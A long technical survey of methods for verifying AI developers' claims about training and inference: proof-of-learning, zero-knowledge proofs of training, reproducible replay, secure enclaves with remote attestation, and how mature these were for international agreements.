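A proof of inference does not show where a model's weights came from, so it cannot establish Claim B, that a developer trained the model on the declared data with the declared amount of computing. In *Proof-of-Learning*, Jia, Yaghini and colleagues (2021) suggested that developers keep a log of each training run. A verifier could later repeat some of the logged steps and check whether they lead to the same weights.

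### Why training is harder to prove than inference

A training step begins with a forward pass through the model, as inference does. The program then works backwards through the layers to find the gradient, a list of numbers that show how the error would change if each weight increased slightly. Finally, it moves every weight against its gradient:

new weights = old weights − η × gradient.

η is the learning rate, which sets the size of each update. A proof of training has to cover the forward pass, the backward pass and the update at every step. The weights also change at every step, so the developer cannot commit to them once and reuse the commitment, as is possible for inference. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), a survey, lists the randomness of training as a further difficulty.

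The number of steps is the main obstacle to proving training cryptographically. In one experiment, Jia and colleagues trained a small image classifier on 50,000 pictures, going through the set 200 times, which makes about 10 million forward passes and as many backward passes. Proving the forward passes alone would have taken more than 50 years at the 163 seconds per picture that Kang and colleagues needed for their smallest model in 2022. Cryptographers therefore concentrated on inference, and *zkDL* (2023) still described the verification of training as largely unexplored.

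Proof-of-learning avoids this cost because it does not prove the arithmetic at all. The verifier simply redoes a sample of it.

### The log and the check

Jia and colleagues define a proof-of-learning as four records, which they write as (W, I, H, A).

| Record | Contents | What the verifier does with it |
|---|---|---|
| W | Checkpoints, which are copies of the weights saved every k steps | Starts from one checkpoint and compares the result with the next |
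| I | Batch indices, which identify the examples used in each step | Loads the same examples in the same order |
| H | Data signatures, which are hashes of those examples | Confirms that nobody has changed the examples since |
| A | Settings such as the learning rate, the model's structure and the update rule | Runs the same kind of step |

The training program writes the log as it runs, without changing the training. The developer encrypts the log so that only the verifier can read it, signs it, and publishes either the encrypted log or a time-stamped signature. A thief cannot copy the encrypted log and claim to have published it first.

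The verifier first checks the starting weights. If the developer says it drew them at random from a known distribution, the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, a standard statistical test, can show whether the first checkpoint looks like such a draw. The weights failed this test after an average of seven training steps for one model and a single step for another, when both models were still barely better than guessing.

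Jia and colleagues note that most models start from the weights of an existing model rather than from random weights. The developer must then supply a log for that model too, and so on back to random weights. The chance that an honest chain of logs passes verification is the product of the chances for each log. If each log passes 95 per cent of the time, a chain of ten passes about 60 per cent of the time.

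Next, the verifier measures the distance between each checkpoint and the one before it. In every epoch, which is one full pass through the training data, the verifier selects the Q largest changes. For each one, the verifier loads the earlier checkpoint, obtains the batches, checks their hashes and repeats the k steps. The log passes if

d(W′, W) ≤ δ

every time, where W′ is the verifier's result, W is the logged checkpoint, d is a measure of distance and δ is the tolerance.

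Suppose a model has weights (0.500, −0.200), the learning rate is 0.1 and the gradient is (0.3, −0.4). The verifier calculates new weights of (0.470, −0.160). If the log has (0.4701, −0.1602), the distance is about 0.0002, which is within a tolerance of 0.001, so the log passes. If the log has (0.45, −0.10), the distance is about 0.06 and the log fails.

### Why a repeated run never matches exactly

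The tolerance is necessary because chips round their results and add numbers in an order that varies from run to run. With three significant digits, (1.00 + 0.004) + 0.004 gives 1.00, because each 0.004 is rounded away. Adding the two small numbers first gives 1.00 + 0.008, which rounds to 1.01. This difference hardly matters in one step, but every later step builds on it.

Jia and colleagues model each training step as the exact update plus a little random noise. Under this model, they show that the entropy of a run, which measures how many different paths it could take, grows in proportion to the number of steps. The number of possible paths therefore grows exponentially.

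They tested this on two image classifiers, ResNet-20 trained on CIFAR-10 and the larger ResNet-50 trained on CIFAR-100. Each run had 200 epochs of 390 steps, with 128 images per batch. They repeated the training from the same starting weights with the same batches, measured how far the result was from the original, and divided this error by the typical distance between two separately trained models of the same design. A normalized error near 1 means that the repeat is about as far from the original as an unrelated model would be. The figures below are for ResNet-20.

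| Measure of distance | Repeating one step | Repeating the whole run | Whole run with deterministic operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of all differences | 0.001 | 0.974 | 0.582 |
| Straight-line distance | 0.001 | 0.955 | 0.569 |
| Largest single difference | 0.001 | 0.769 | 0.307 |
| Difference in direction (cosine) | 0.000 | 0.914 | 0.460 |

An honest repeat of the whole training run ends with weights almost as far from the original's as those of an unrelated model, so a verifier would learn very little by comparing only the final weights. Repeating short stretches works because the verifier returns to a logged checkpoint before errors build up. The tolerance must be larger than the worst honest error and smaller than the distance between unrelated models.

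The last column shows the results when the team restricted the software to reproducible operations. The error fell by about half, but training became much slower and the model lost more than a percentage point of accuracy. With ResNet-50 the error did not fall, probably because these settings did not control the main source of randomness.

### What the check costs and what it reveals

Three formulas describe the burden on each side. With E epochs of S steps, the developer stores ES/k checkpoints and the verifier repeats EQk steps. If the developer reveals only the batches that the verifier asks for, the expected share of the dataset revealed is

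1 − (1 − Qk/S)^E.

If a model is trained for 200 epochs of 400 steps, with a checkpoint every 10 steps, and the verifier checks two of these 10-step intervals per epoch, the verifier repeats 4,000 of the 80,000 steps, or 5 per cent. In each epoch it also sees 5 per cent of the data. Because the data is reshuffled every epoch, the checks keep reaching new examples. The verifier has seen about half of the dataset after 14 epochs and over 99.99 per cent after 200. Large language models are trained on most of their text only once or a few times, so the same rate of checking would reveal much less of it.

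The storage needed for the checkpoints depends on the size of the model. The log in this example has 200 × 400/10 = 8,000 checkpoints. For a model of 270,000 weights, about the size of ResNet-20, the checkpoints take up about 9 GB at 4 bytes per weight. For a model of 175 billion weights, the size of GPT-3, they take up about 2.8 million GB, even at 2 bytes per weight.

Saving checkpoints less often reduces storage but gives the verifier more work. Many developers already save one checkpoint per epoch, and Jia and colleagues found that the reproduction error was still well below 1 at that interval. The larger model would then need only 70,000 GB. But the verifier would have to repeat a whole epoch to check any update in it, so checking even one update per epoch would mean repeating the entire training run.

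Storing hashes instead of checkpoints would save most of the space, but the verifier's recomputed weights always differ slightly from the prover's, so the hashes would never match. Jia and colleagues left the design of fingerprints that tolerate small differences to future work.

### A trusted verifier

Jia and colleagues designed the scheme for two situations in which the verifier may see everything. In an ownership dispute, a court or similar authority must decide who trained a stolen model. In outsourced training, a model's owner divides the work among computers that may be faulty or hostile. The owner, who acts as the verifier, already has the data and receives the weights.

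In an inspection between rivals, the developer wants to protect the finished model, which is among the checkpoints. A zero-knowledge proof keeps the weights hidden, and anyone can check it. A proof-of-learning requires a verifier whom the developer trusts with the model and its data, and who has suitable chips and time to use them. However, it lets the developer train with ordinary arithmetic and little extra computing. Jia and colleagues suggest that secure multiparty computation could hide the data from the verifier, but this would add a large overhead.

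The soundness of a zero-knowledge proof limits the chance that a false claim passes. Proof-of-learning has no such limit, and its security depends on an argument about how much work a forger would have to do.

### The original security argument and what remains of it

Jia and colleagues argued that forging a log would take at least as much computation as honest training. *Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think* (2022) later found that this claim did not hold.

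The original argument was about a forger who has the finished weights and the training data but not the log, and who tries to work backwards from the weights to a plausible starting point. Undoing a training step requires calculating at least one gradient, so each backward step takes at least as much computation as a forward one. In the team's experiments it took far more, and the resulting starting weights failed the test for randomness. The team knew of no way to prove that this would always be so, and presented it as a conjecture.

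A forger could also work forwards, by joining the start of a fresh training run to the stolen weights. This leaves a sudden jump in the log, which was about as large as the distance between unrelated models, so the verifier checks the largest changes. Checking the largest change in each epoch found the jump, whereas checking 200 randomly chosen steps would have had only a 1 in 390 chance of finding it.

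Without the security claim, a log that passes no longer shows that its owner did the training, but logs still have some uses. An honest developer's log still passes, because passing depends only on the reproduction errors. A time-stamped log still shows that somebody held certain checkpoints on a certain date, which could help settle who had a model first. Repeating a few steps can also expose a faulty chip or a careless contractor in outsourced training.

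### Testing claim B

Claim B reverses the roles that Jia and colleagues assumed. The party who might cheat is now the developer, who has the log, every checkpoint and all the data. Even an unforgeable log would leave two gaps.

The log covers only the steps the developer declares, so it could establish a minimum amount of computation but not a maximum. The test of the starting weights helps a little because it checks for undeclared earlier training of the same model.

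The other gap is that different datasets can account for the same weights. Thudi, Jia and colleagues (2021) showed this in *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning*, a study of how to remove the influence of particular examples from a model. A training step uses only the average gradient of its batch. If two examples have gradients of 2 and 4 for some weight, two others with gradients of 1 and 5 would move that weight by exactly the same amount, because both pairs average 3. Real models have very many weights and the match is only approximate, but the team found close matches with standard models and datasets.

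A log therefore shows only that the declared data could have produced each checked step, and it cannot prove that a particular medical record or book was not used in training. Thudi and colleagues did not present this as an attack on proof-of-learning, which was meant for disputes with model thieves. They concluded that an auditor must examine the training process itself, and proposed verifiable computation for this.

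### Checking the result instead of the history

A verifier may care less about how a model was trained than about whether it is any good. *Interactive Proofs for Verifying Machine Learning* (Goldwasser, Rothblum and colleagues, 2021) studied how to verify a model's quality for learning in general. Shafer, a co-author, described a seller who offers a buyer a model that is 80 per cent accurate in a lecture titled *Interactive Proofs For Verifying ML* (2026). The buyer can confirm that figure on a sample of labelled examples. But 80 per cent is excellent if the remaining cases are unpredictable, and poor if another model could reach 95 per cent.

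Goldwasser and colleagues therefore ask for more than a test of accuracy. The verifier should accept a model h only if

error(h) ≤ error(best model in the class) + ε,

and must reject worse ones with high probability, even if the prover lies. Finding the best model would mean doing the learning again, so the aim is to use the prover's help to get by with less data or cheaper data.

This works for some classes of functions. One of their protocols handles functions that combine a few simple patterns in the input. The prover must be able to request the correct label of any input it chooses, while the verifier needs only randomly drawn examples. For another class, however, they proved that verifying takes almost as many examples as learning. *On the Power of Interactive Proofs for Learning* (2024) added protocols for further classes of functions with yes-or-no answers. These results are theorems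 about simple functions, not methods for large neural networks. The protocols also accept a good model whatever its training data, so they do not help with claim B.

Liang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *zkLLMPoT*, applied a similar idea to language models. The auditor first chooses a measure of performance and an acceptable range. As in Kang and colleagues' protocol for checking accuracy, the developer commits to the weights before seeing the test texts, then gives a zero-knowledge proof of the score. The usual measure is the loss, which is lower when the model gives the correct tokens a higher probability. In earlier research cited in the paper, further training on biomedical text reduced the loss on such text from 1.32 to 0.99, which raised the typical probability of the correct token from 27 to 37 per cent. The proof can easily distinguish changes of that size.

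The proving work does not increase with the length of the training run, because the proof covers only forward passes through the finished model. For a text of 512 tokens, Liang and colleagues estimate that proving takes 41 to 59 seconds for models with 1.1 to 1.5 billion weights and 131 seconds for 13 billion. They based these estimates on the summed timings of separate operations on artificial numbers, and did not time a complete proof.

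The method can also measure the loss on a single text. An unusually low loss suggests that the model memorised the text, which would be evidence against a developer's claim that it was not in the training data. A normal loss does not prove that the text was absent. Liang and colleagues warn against reading their certificates as evidence of a model's provenance or general safety.

### Zero-knowledge proofs of training since 2023

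Other researchers have tried to prove the training steps themselves. Garg and colleagues published early proofs in 2023 for logistic regression, a simple statistical model. In 2024, Kaizen introduced a way to combine the proofs of many steps. ZKAudit has the developer commit to both the dataset and the weights and prove that training on the dataset produced the weights. An auditor can then ask for further facts about them. Confidential-DPproof proves that training added the noise that differential privacy requires. The table gives resource requirements that Liang and colleagues collected from the original papers, except for Garg and colleagues' system, which they ran again themselves.

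| System | Type of model | Weights | Proving time | Checking time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Garg and colleagues | Logistic regression | 1,000 | 10 min, after 62 min for commitments | 30 s |
| Confidential-DPproof | Logistic regression | 41,000 | 100 h | 100 h |
| ZKAudit | Image classifier | 3.5 million | 5.5 min per step | 0.006 s |
| Kaizen | Image classifier | 10.1 million | 14.7 min per step | 0.13 s |

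At Kaizen's speed, proving the 78,000 steps of a run like the ones in Jia and colleagues' experiments would take more than two years. zkDL was much faster, needing less than a second per step for 10 million weights, according to *Training Witnesses* (Liu and Sharma, 2026). At that speed, 78,000 steps would take less than a day. But the largest models now have about a hundred thousand times as many weights.

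Fine-tuning, the further training of a finished model for a particular purpose, is easier to prove. As Xia and colleagues explain, a developer can leave the large model unchanged and train only a small add-on, called an adapter. A 2026 system, VeriLoRA, proves one step of this training for a model of 13 billion weights in about 250 seconds. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) describes a proof that the developer also followed rules about the data. The proof fails if the developer uses an example from outside the approved set, exceeds a quota, skips an update or changes a setting. The examples stay hidden.

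This comes close to the data half of claim B, but only for fine-tuning. Another drawback is that most proofs of training reveal the training method. *A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines* (2025) points out that this method is often a trade secret, yet the public procedure for checking the proof effectively contains it.

### Reproducible training and sampled replay

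Verification by repeating the training has also advanced, mainly because researchers have learned to control the randomness. *Optimistic verifiable training by controlling hardware nondeterminism* (Srivastava, Arora and Boneh, 2024) describes a scheme in which an auditor who doubts a developer's result repeats the training on a different type of chip and gets identical weights, so hashes can be used to check them. Each side stores hashes of its weights in a Merkle tree, and the two first compare the hashes from the middle of the run. If these match, the disputed step is in the second half, and otherwise it is in the first. Halving the range repeatedly finds the disputed step among 78,000 in about 17 comparisons. The auditor still has to do all the training and needs the data.

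Liu and Sharma returned to sampling. They say proof-of-learning is impractical at scale because it saves and moves checkpoints so often. Their system instead records a small fingerprint of the weights before and after every step, along with a hash of the data, and links each record to the one before. It decides at random whether to repeat a step only after recording it. If each step has a 1 per cent chance of being repeated, a developer who tampered with 300 steps would have a 0.99^300, or about 5 per cent, chance of escaping detection.

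The tests covered models of 100 million to 2 billion weights. On two chips, the system lengthened training by at most 19 per cent and used at most 11 per cent more memory. The verifier needs the starting weights and the finished model, so the method suits models that the developer is willing to share. It also relies on a recording program that runs on the developer's machine, which the developer must not be able to alter. The current version protects this program only by disguising its code.

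*Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible* (Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang, 2026) proposes a way to verify how the largest models were trained while keeping their weights secret. Before the run begins, the developer would commit to the data, the starting weights and a private description of the training method. During the run, the developer's chips would publish hashes of intermediate results, while the auditor's device recorded the traffic between machines. The auditor could then pick any step and ask for a zero-knowledge proof that a random sample of its numbers is correct. If at least 1 per cent of the numbers in a calculation were wrong, the probability that 4,605 random checks would miss them all is about 10⁻²⁰.

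The proofs would cover the chips' actual floating-point arithmetic instead of a rounded version. They could also track the total computing used and fail if it exceeded a declared limit. This would cap the declared run's computing, which proof-of-learning does not do.

Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues estimate that the scheme would add 2 to 10 per cent to the cost of training a model of 405 billion weights, or $2 million to $10 million on a $100 million run. Most of the added cost comes from making the chips' computations reproducible. They found that exact reproducibility slowed the training of a 7-billion-weight model on eight chips by 1.6 to 8.2 per cent, a far smaller slowdown than Jia and colleagues found in 2021. But one common way of dividing a model among chips would lose 64 to 89 per cent of its communication speed. The scheme needs only modest storage, about 81,000 GB, because the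 developer keeps just the last 100 sets of weights. Checking an older step would require keeping more sets or recreating the weights from earlier checkpoints.

Nobody has built this system. The team expects a working proof of concept to take about three years and lists 13 unsolved problems. The riskiest is proving the backward pass, which they say no one has done for even a million weights. Kaizen has done it for 10.1 million, so their claim can be true only if it refers to the chips' own floating-point arithmetic. Earlier proofs used whole numbers instead.

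Other groups are trying to check data centres without proving anything about a particular model. *Verifiable constraints on frontier training via proofs of compartmentalization*, presented at a 2026 conference, argues that inference naturally splits into separate compartments but that frontier training cannot be split this way. An inspector could therefore confirm that a data centre is not training a frontier model without requiring its owner to stop serving customers or disclose confidential details.

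The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies the risks of advanced AI, has a plan closer to the original proof-of-learning. MIRI's *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* proposes recording network traffic and later repeating random samples of the work on computers with no outside connection. It keeps zero-knowledge proofs as a fallback in case they mature and become the better choice.

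## Secure enclaves and remote attestation: trusting a chip instead of a proof

A verifier who cannot repeat a computation or wait for a proof of it may still be able to rely on the chip that did the work. A secure enclave is an isolated part of a chip that should stop even the machine's owner from reading or altering its contents. Remote attestation is a chip's signed statement of which software it is running. With both, a developer could keep its machines and weights and run a model at close to normal speed, while an outsider learned which program had run. Enclaves are already common in consumer devices such as iPhones, which Brundage and colleagues note use one to store the face data for unlocking the screen.

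### How an enclave isolates a program

On an ordinary computer, the operating system can read every program's memory, so whoever controls the operating system can copy a model or a set of test questions. A processor with enclaves blocks this access to data in an enclave. That data is readable only inside the processor, which typically encrypts it before sending it to main memory.

*Efficient Deep Learning on Multi-Source Private Data* (Hynes, Cheng and Song, 2018) describes the attacker that such a design must withstand. The attacker controls the computer and can read its main memory, feed false information to the program, and stop and restart it at will, but cannot reach inside the processor. Because the owner can switch the machine off, an enclave can protect a secret test but cannot guarantee that the test will finish.

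### From the key in the chip to the signed report

Attestation begins at the factory, where the manufacturer gives each chip its own private key, a secret number that the chip uses to sign messages. The manufacturer also issues a certificate for the matching public key, which anyone can use to check the signatures. Edgeless Systems' *Nvidia Hopper H100* explains that the private key in NVIDIA's H100 AI chip is burned into fuses during production.

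When the enclave starts, the processor computes a hash of the program it loads, called the measurement. The verifier sends a fresh random number, and the chip signs the measurement and the number together in a report, so the chip's owner cannot reuse an old one. The verifier checks the manufacturer's certificate, then the signature, then whether the measurement matches the hash of the expected program. The report can also include a new public key created inside the enclave, which the verifier uses to send data that only this enclave can decrypt.

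Suppose an examiner has approved a program that loads a model, hashes its weights and stops unless the hash matches the one the developer published. If the developer deletes this check, the program's measurement changes and the examiner rejects the report.

The measurement identifies the program but does not show that it is harmless, so someone still has to read the code. Hynes and colleagues kept the core of their system, Myelin, to about 1,500 lines for this reason. They estimated that running a standard numerical library in the enclave would have meant trusting more than 100,000 lines.

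### What the verifier has to trust

Myelin ran on Intel's SGX enclaves, where trust ultimately depends on Intel, its private key and the keys it assigns to each processor. Hynes and colleagues call this a strong assumption. The verifier must also trust that the chip's design has no serious flaws or hidden functions, and that nobody with physical access has extracted the chip's key. A zero-knowledge proof requires none of this, because its soundness does not depend on who built or owns the machine.

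| Possible failure | Zero-knowledge proof | Attestation |
|---|---|---|
| The developer controls the machine | A false claim still fails | A false claim fails only if the chip resists tampering |
| The manufacturer certifies a key that is outside any real chip | No effect | Forged reports pass |
| The chip has a hidden function | A false claim still fails, but the weights may leak | Forged reports may pass and secrets may leak |
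| Someone breaks the underlying cryptography | Forged proofs may pass | Forged reports may pass |

Anyone who holds a single stolen attestation key can sign a report about any program, and the signature will pass verification until the manufacturer revokes the key's certificate.

### Benchmarks before 2023

In April 2020, Brundage and colleagues reported that enclaves were available on general-purpose chips but not on accelerators, the specialised chips that developers increasingly used for AI. To illustrate the overhead, they cited Myelin's results for training ResNet-32, a small image classifier, on the CIFAR-10 dataset. One epoch took 12.9 minutes in the enclave and 12.3 minutes outside it, and accuracy was 90.8 per cent in the enclave and 92.4 per cent outside.

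Myelin normally adds noise during training to provide differential privacy. The original paper shows that without this noise, accuracy was the same as in ordinary training, so the enclave did not cause the loss of accuracy.

| Model | Where it was trained | Minutes per epoch | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-32 | Outside the enclave | 12.3 | 92.4% |
| ResNet-32 | Enclave, with noise | 12.9 | 90.8% |
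| ResNet-32 | Enclave, without noise | 11.4 | 92.4% |
| VGG9 | Outside the enclave | 6.12 | 89.5% |
| VGG9 | Enclave, with noise | 6.68 | 84.4% |
| VGG9 | Enclave, without noise | 6.68 | 89.5% |

The enclave lengthened training by 5 to 9 per cent when noise was added, and one run without noise was faster than ordinary training. On the same image classifier, Myelin processed 1,111 pictures per second, while Gazelle, which relies on cryptography, processed 0.08.

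These figures compare an enclave with the same processor outside an enclave, but serious AI work ran on GPUs, graphics chips that do many multiplications at once. Tramèr and Boneh (2018) found in *Slalom* that an unprotected GPU ran image classifiers at least 50 times as fast as an enclave on a desktop processor. Intel's enclaves had only 128 MB of protected memory and slowed down sharply when a program needed more. A language model with 7 billion weights needs about 14,000 MB at two bytes per weight.

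### Slalom and the first confidential GPUs

Tramèr and Boneh's system, Slalom, combined an enclave with an untrusted GPU. Comparisons such as ReLU make up only about 1.5 per cent of the computation in VGG16, one of their test models, so the enclave did those itself, gave the weighted sums to the GPU, and checked the GPU's answers with Freivalds' test. The values precomputed for this test took up 36 MB, compared with 550 MB for the full model, so they fit in the enclave's protected memory.

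The enclave can also hide the inputs from the GPU. Suppose a layer multiplies its input by 7, the input is 5 and arithmetic wraps around at 101. In advance, the enclave picks a random number, 20, and calculates 7 × 20 = 140, which wraps to 39. It later adds 20 to the input and sends the GPU 25. The GPU returns 7 × 25 = 175, which wraps to 74, and the enclave subtracts 39 to get 35. The enclave must pick a new random number each time.

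Slalom was 6 to 20 times faster than running the whole model in the enclave, or 4 to 11 times faster when it also hid the inputs. On a 50-layer network, the GPU's chance of getting a wrong result accepted was less than 1 in 22 billion. The GPU sees the weights, but this does not matter in an inspection where the developer owns the GPU and only the examiner's questions must stay hidden from it. Tramèr and Boneh left training as an open problem, partly because the weights change after every batch, which makes the precomputed values useless.

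Brundage and colleagues recommended that industry and academia develop security features for the accelerators themselves. They acknowledged that each new chip design would need new investment, which is hard to recover if the design sells in small numbers or is soon replaced. One feature they considered particularly promising was a guarantee that a model never leaves a given chip.

NVIDIA announced the H100 in March 2022 (Smith, 2022, *NVIDIA Hopper GPU Architecture and H100 Accelerator Announced*). Edgeless Systems, which sells software for such chips, describes it as the first AI accelerator with comprehensive features for confidential computing, the industry's name for work done in attested enclaves. The chip reached the market in late 2022, but developers could not yet use it as an enclave because the software for these features was not available until July 2023. *NVIDIA H100 Confidential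 Computing* (McDowell, 2024) dates the features' general release to the end of April 2024.

### Enclaves and the three claims

For claim A, that the deployed model is the one an examiner tested, the developer can run a published program in an enclave that signs every answer together with the hash of the weights. The enclave runs the original model, not a whole-number version, and adds so little computation that the developer can sign every reply instead of a sample. A customer still learns only about her own answers. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, suggest extending the evidence with secure boot, which makes a chip run only approved system software. That software could record everything the chip does, so the developer could not leave out an inconvenient computation.

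For claim B, that the developer trained the model on the declared data with the declared amount of computing, the enclave could sign a certificate that links the data, the training code and the finished weights. This avoids a weakness of proof-of-learning, in which a different dataset could account for the same weights, because the program hashes the data it uses. With secure boot, the records could also show that the declared chips did no other training, but they could not reveal undeclared chips. Baker and colleagues add that a model or dataset is difficult to recognise if the developer has disguised it.

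Enclaves are especially well suited to claim C, that the model answers fewer than 20 of 100 secret questions correctly. Both sides read the test program and check the enclave's report before sending their encrypted secrets. The program releases only a pass or a fail, which limits what a dishonest examiner could extract through carefully chosen questions. The outside tests of Google's Gemini model in August 2026 followed this general approach. Generating written answers in an enclave takes little longer than usual, whereas it could take months under multiparty computation.

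### Low overhead and little trust between rivals

These advantages could well be decisive for a regulator and a company in the same country. In 2022, the cryptographic methods were slow even for small models, while an enclave on a general-purpose chip added only a few per cent to the running time. The regulator might also reasonably trust the manufacturer.

Rival states have far less reason to trust a chip's manufacturer. NVIDIA is American, and its Chinese competitor Huawei has also developed or announced confidential computing. A Chinese inspector would have to trust that no US agency had persuaded NVIDIA to certify a false key, and an American inspector would have the same worry about Huawei. The chip's owner might also suspect that a chip from a rival country contained a hidden function for spying. The sealed "information barrier" once proposed for warhead inspections raised the same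 difficulty.

Inspection cannot easily settle these doubts. Harack, Trager and colleagues write in *Verification for International AI Governance* that an advanced chip has tens of billions of transistors across dozens of layers, and that nobody knows how to examine them all without destroying the chip. Destructively testing a few dozen chips would not show that the others were identical. Watching the production line would help, but it could expose some of the industry's most valuable secrets.

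A state that owns the machine is also an unusually capable adversary. Researchers have repeatedly broken commercial enclaves, and NVIDIA did not design the H100's protections to withstand sophisticated physical attacks.

### What AI chips attest in 2026

An H100's report shows that the chip is genuine and that its firmware, the built-in software that controls it, is in an approved state. The report does not identify the model. To do that, the developer needs a measured program on the main processor that hashes the weights, as in the examples above.

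The protected area has grown from one chip to many. NVIDIA's release notes describe a mode in which eight linked GPUs from the Hopper generation, which includes the H100, work for one protected virtual machine. NVIDIA's newer Vera Rubin NVL72 is a rack of 72 GPUs and 36 general-purpose processors. According to VentureBeat, it is the first system to offer confidential computing across a whole rack, and it encrypts all the links between these chips. CRN Asia's *Nvidia touts new storage platform, confidential computing for Vera Rubin NVL72* (2026) reported in January that partners would offer the system from the second half of the year.

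A verifier then has to check dozens of GPUs, processors and network switches as a single trusted system, which a June 2026 talk at the Confidential Computing Summit described as a challenge. The talk also covered NVIDIA's method for linking several machines. Frontier training would need many such links, since a run on 10,000 GPUs would occupy about 139 racks.

### What inspectors would still need

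Recent reports disagree about how much today's enclaves can contribute to an international agreement. Harack and colleagues see potential for a rapid rollout because the features already exist on leading chips, though they want research on resistance to extremely sophisticated attacks. Baker and colleagues think the security of current and next-generation AI chips is unlikely to be robust enough. One reason is that the same chip does the AI work and verifies it, so stronger security can lower performance or delay release. A flaw in the hardware may also be impossible to repair after manufacture. Baker and colleagues calculate that replacing 4 million H100s, roughly the number of data-centre GPUs NVIDIA shipped in 2023, would cost $120 billion at $30,000 each.

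Baker and colleagues list what would make the chips more trustworthy. Engineers would need a way to scan a chip's layout and check it against the published design. They would also need open, thoroughly tested designs for secure boot, confidential computing and tamper protection, and the leading manufacturers would have to adopt them. Finally, they would need a way to identify the code, model and data in use even when the owner tries to hide them.

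Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, cites an estimate that new governance functions on chips would take 18 months to 4 years to develop and another 4 years to deploy widely. He finds that the hardware functions a treaty would need most are the least mature. He argues that inspectors should aim for hardware on which tampering leaves evidence, as nuclear inspectors do, rather than demand chips that nobody can alter.

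Harack and colleagues propose reducing the trust placed in any one chip. The developer's machines would publish commitments to all the code and data they use. The developer would later send the encrypted originals to a neutral data centre that both sides had inspected and continued to monitor. Computers there would confirm that the originals matched the commitments, run the verifier's secret tests on them and release only the results. The centre would then delete the data.

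The commitments could come from confidential computing, from separate devices that record network traffic, or from both. Separate devices do not need the most advanced manufacturing, so two rival states could build simpler ones together and inspect them more easily. Harack and colleagues think such devices might take only several months to design, build and deploy, but acknowledge the cost and difficulty at scale are uncertain.

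Scher and Thiergart (2024) argue in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* that greater access, such as physical inspections of data centres, can often substitute for technical methods that are not yet feasible. Such inspections bring back the trade-off between assurance and exposure that Coe and Vaynman identified.

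## How mature the techniques were at the end of 2022

In 2022 millions of people carried a secure enclave in their phones, but no developer could yet use one on the accelerators that ran large language models. Zero-knowledge proofs protected real payments, while the proofs made for AI covered small image classifiers. Whether a technique was mature depended on the job, so the word needs separate tests:

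1. Someone has proved a theorem that the method is secure under stated assumptions.
2. A prototype runs on some AI model.
3. The method works at the scale of frontier models, the largest and most capable of their time.
4. People who are not specialists in the method can apply it.
5. A recognised body has published standards for it.
6. Someone relies on it in earnest, so that a failure would cost money or expose secrets.

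A technique can pass a later test and fail an earlier one. The grades below are for the end of 2022.

| Test | Secure multiparty computation | Zero-knowledge proofs | Proof-of-learning | Secure enclaves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Theorem | Yes | Yes | No | Only for the signatures |
| Prototype on an AI model | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Scale of frontier models | No | No | No | No |
| Use by non-specialists | No | No | Partly | Yes, on general-purpose processors |
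| Standards | Yes, general ones | Partly | No | Drafts |
| Reliance in earnest | Yes, outside AI | Yes, outside AI | No | Yes, outside AI |

Structured transparency has no column because it is a way of designing arrangements, and an arrangement can be no more mature than the tools it uses.

The theory was old by the standards of computing. Garfinkel dates secure multiparty computation (MPC) to 1982, zero-knowledge proofs to 1985 and SNARKs to 2010. Most of the theorems that make these methods practical depend on unproven assumptions about hard problems. Proof-of-learning rested only on a conjecture, which no longer held by 2022. For enclaves, cryptographic theory covers the signature on the chip's report, but keeping the signing key secret depends on the chip's engineering.

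### The gap in scale

The next table compares one model from the research on each technique with two large models of the time, OpenAI's GPT-3 (2020), with 175 billion weights, and Google's PaLM (2022), with 540 billion. The gap is measured in orders of magnitude, which is the base-10 logarithm of the ratio between two sizes. For example, GPT-3 is about 515 times as large as a model with 340 million weights, and log₁₀ 515 is about 2.7.

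| Technique | Model in the research | Weights | GPT-3 is larger by | PaLM is larger by | Gap in orders of magnitude |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MPC | Iron's largest language model | 340 million | 515 times | 1,600 times | 2.7 to 3.2 |
| Enclave with an untrusted GPU | VGG16, run by Slalom | 138 million | 1,270 times | 3,900 times | 3.1 to 3.6 |
| Proof-of-learning | ResNet-50 | 24 million | 7,300 times | 22,500 times | 3.9 to 4.4 |
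| Zero-knowledge proof of inference | MobileNet v2 | 2 million | 87,500 times | 270,000 times | 4.9 to 5.4 |

A model's weight count is a crude measure of how hard it is to verify. An image classifier applies the same weights at many positions in an image, so VGG16 needs about 15 billion multiplications per image. GPT-3 uses each weight roughly once per token, so it needs about 175 billion multiplications per token, only eleven times as many. A 500-token reply takes more than 5,000 times as many as VGG16 needs for one image.

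The table also shows the models researchers had tried, not necessarily the largest the techniques could handle. Proof-of-learning for a larger model would mainly have needed more storage and more chips. With the cryptographic methods, each extra weight meant more work, at an overhead of a thousandfold or more.

The size gap between leading models and the models these techniques can handle has since narrowed more for proofs than for MPC. FlashProve's proofs cover a model within a factor of ten of the size of today's leading trillion-weight models, while the largest model run entirely under MPC is still nearly 100 times smaller.

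### Official judgements of readiness

Governments and scientific academies had been assessing the maturity of "privacy-enhancing technologies", a group that includes MPC, homomorphic encryption and enclaves. The Royal Society's *Protecting privacy in practice* (2019) rated several of them on a scale from ENISA, the European Union's cybersecurity agency. The scale starts with *idea*, an informal proposal. *Research* requires at least one academic paper arguing that the method is secure, and *proof of concept* requires running code. A *pilot* has real users on a small scale, and a *product* is generally available and has a significant number of users. The last category is *outdated*.

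| Technology | Rating in March 2019 |
|---|---|
| Secure enclaves | Product |
| Partial homomorphic encryption (additions or multiplications, not both) | Product |
| Somewhat homomorphic encryption (a limited number of both) | Pilot |
| Fully homomorphic encryption (any computation) | Research to proof of concept |
| MPC for matching lists or querying a database privately | Product |
| MPC for other purposes | Proof of concept to pilot |
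| Differential privacy | Pilot |

The scale measures how widely people use a technology, not how large a computation it can handle. Enclaves counted as a product because any customer of Microsoft's cloud could rent one from September 2017, but the Royal Society still listed their small memory as a problem. It also warned of side-channel attacks, in which an attacker infers secrets from outward signs such as timing. MPC, by contrast, required organisations to hire experts and develop custom protocols.

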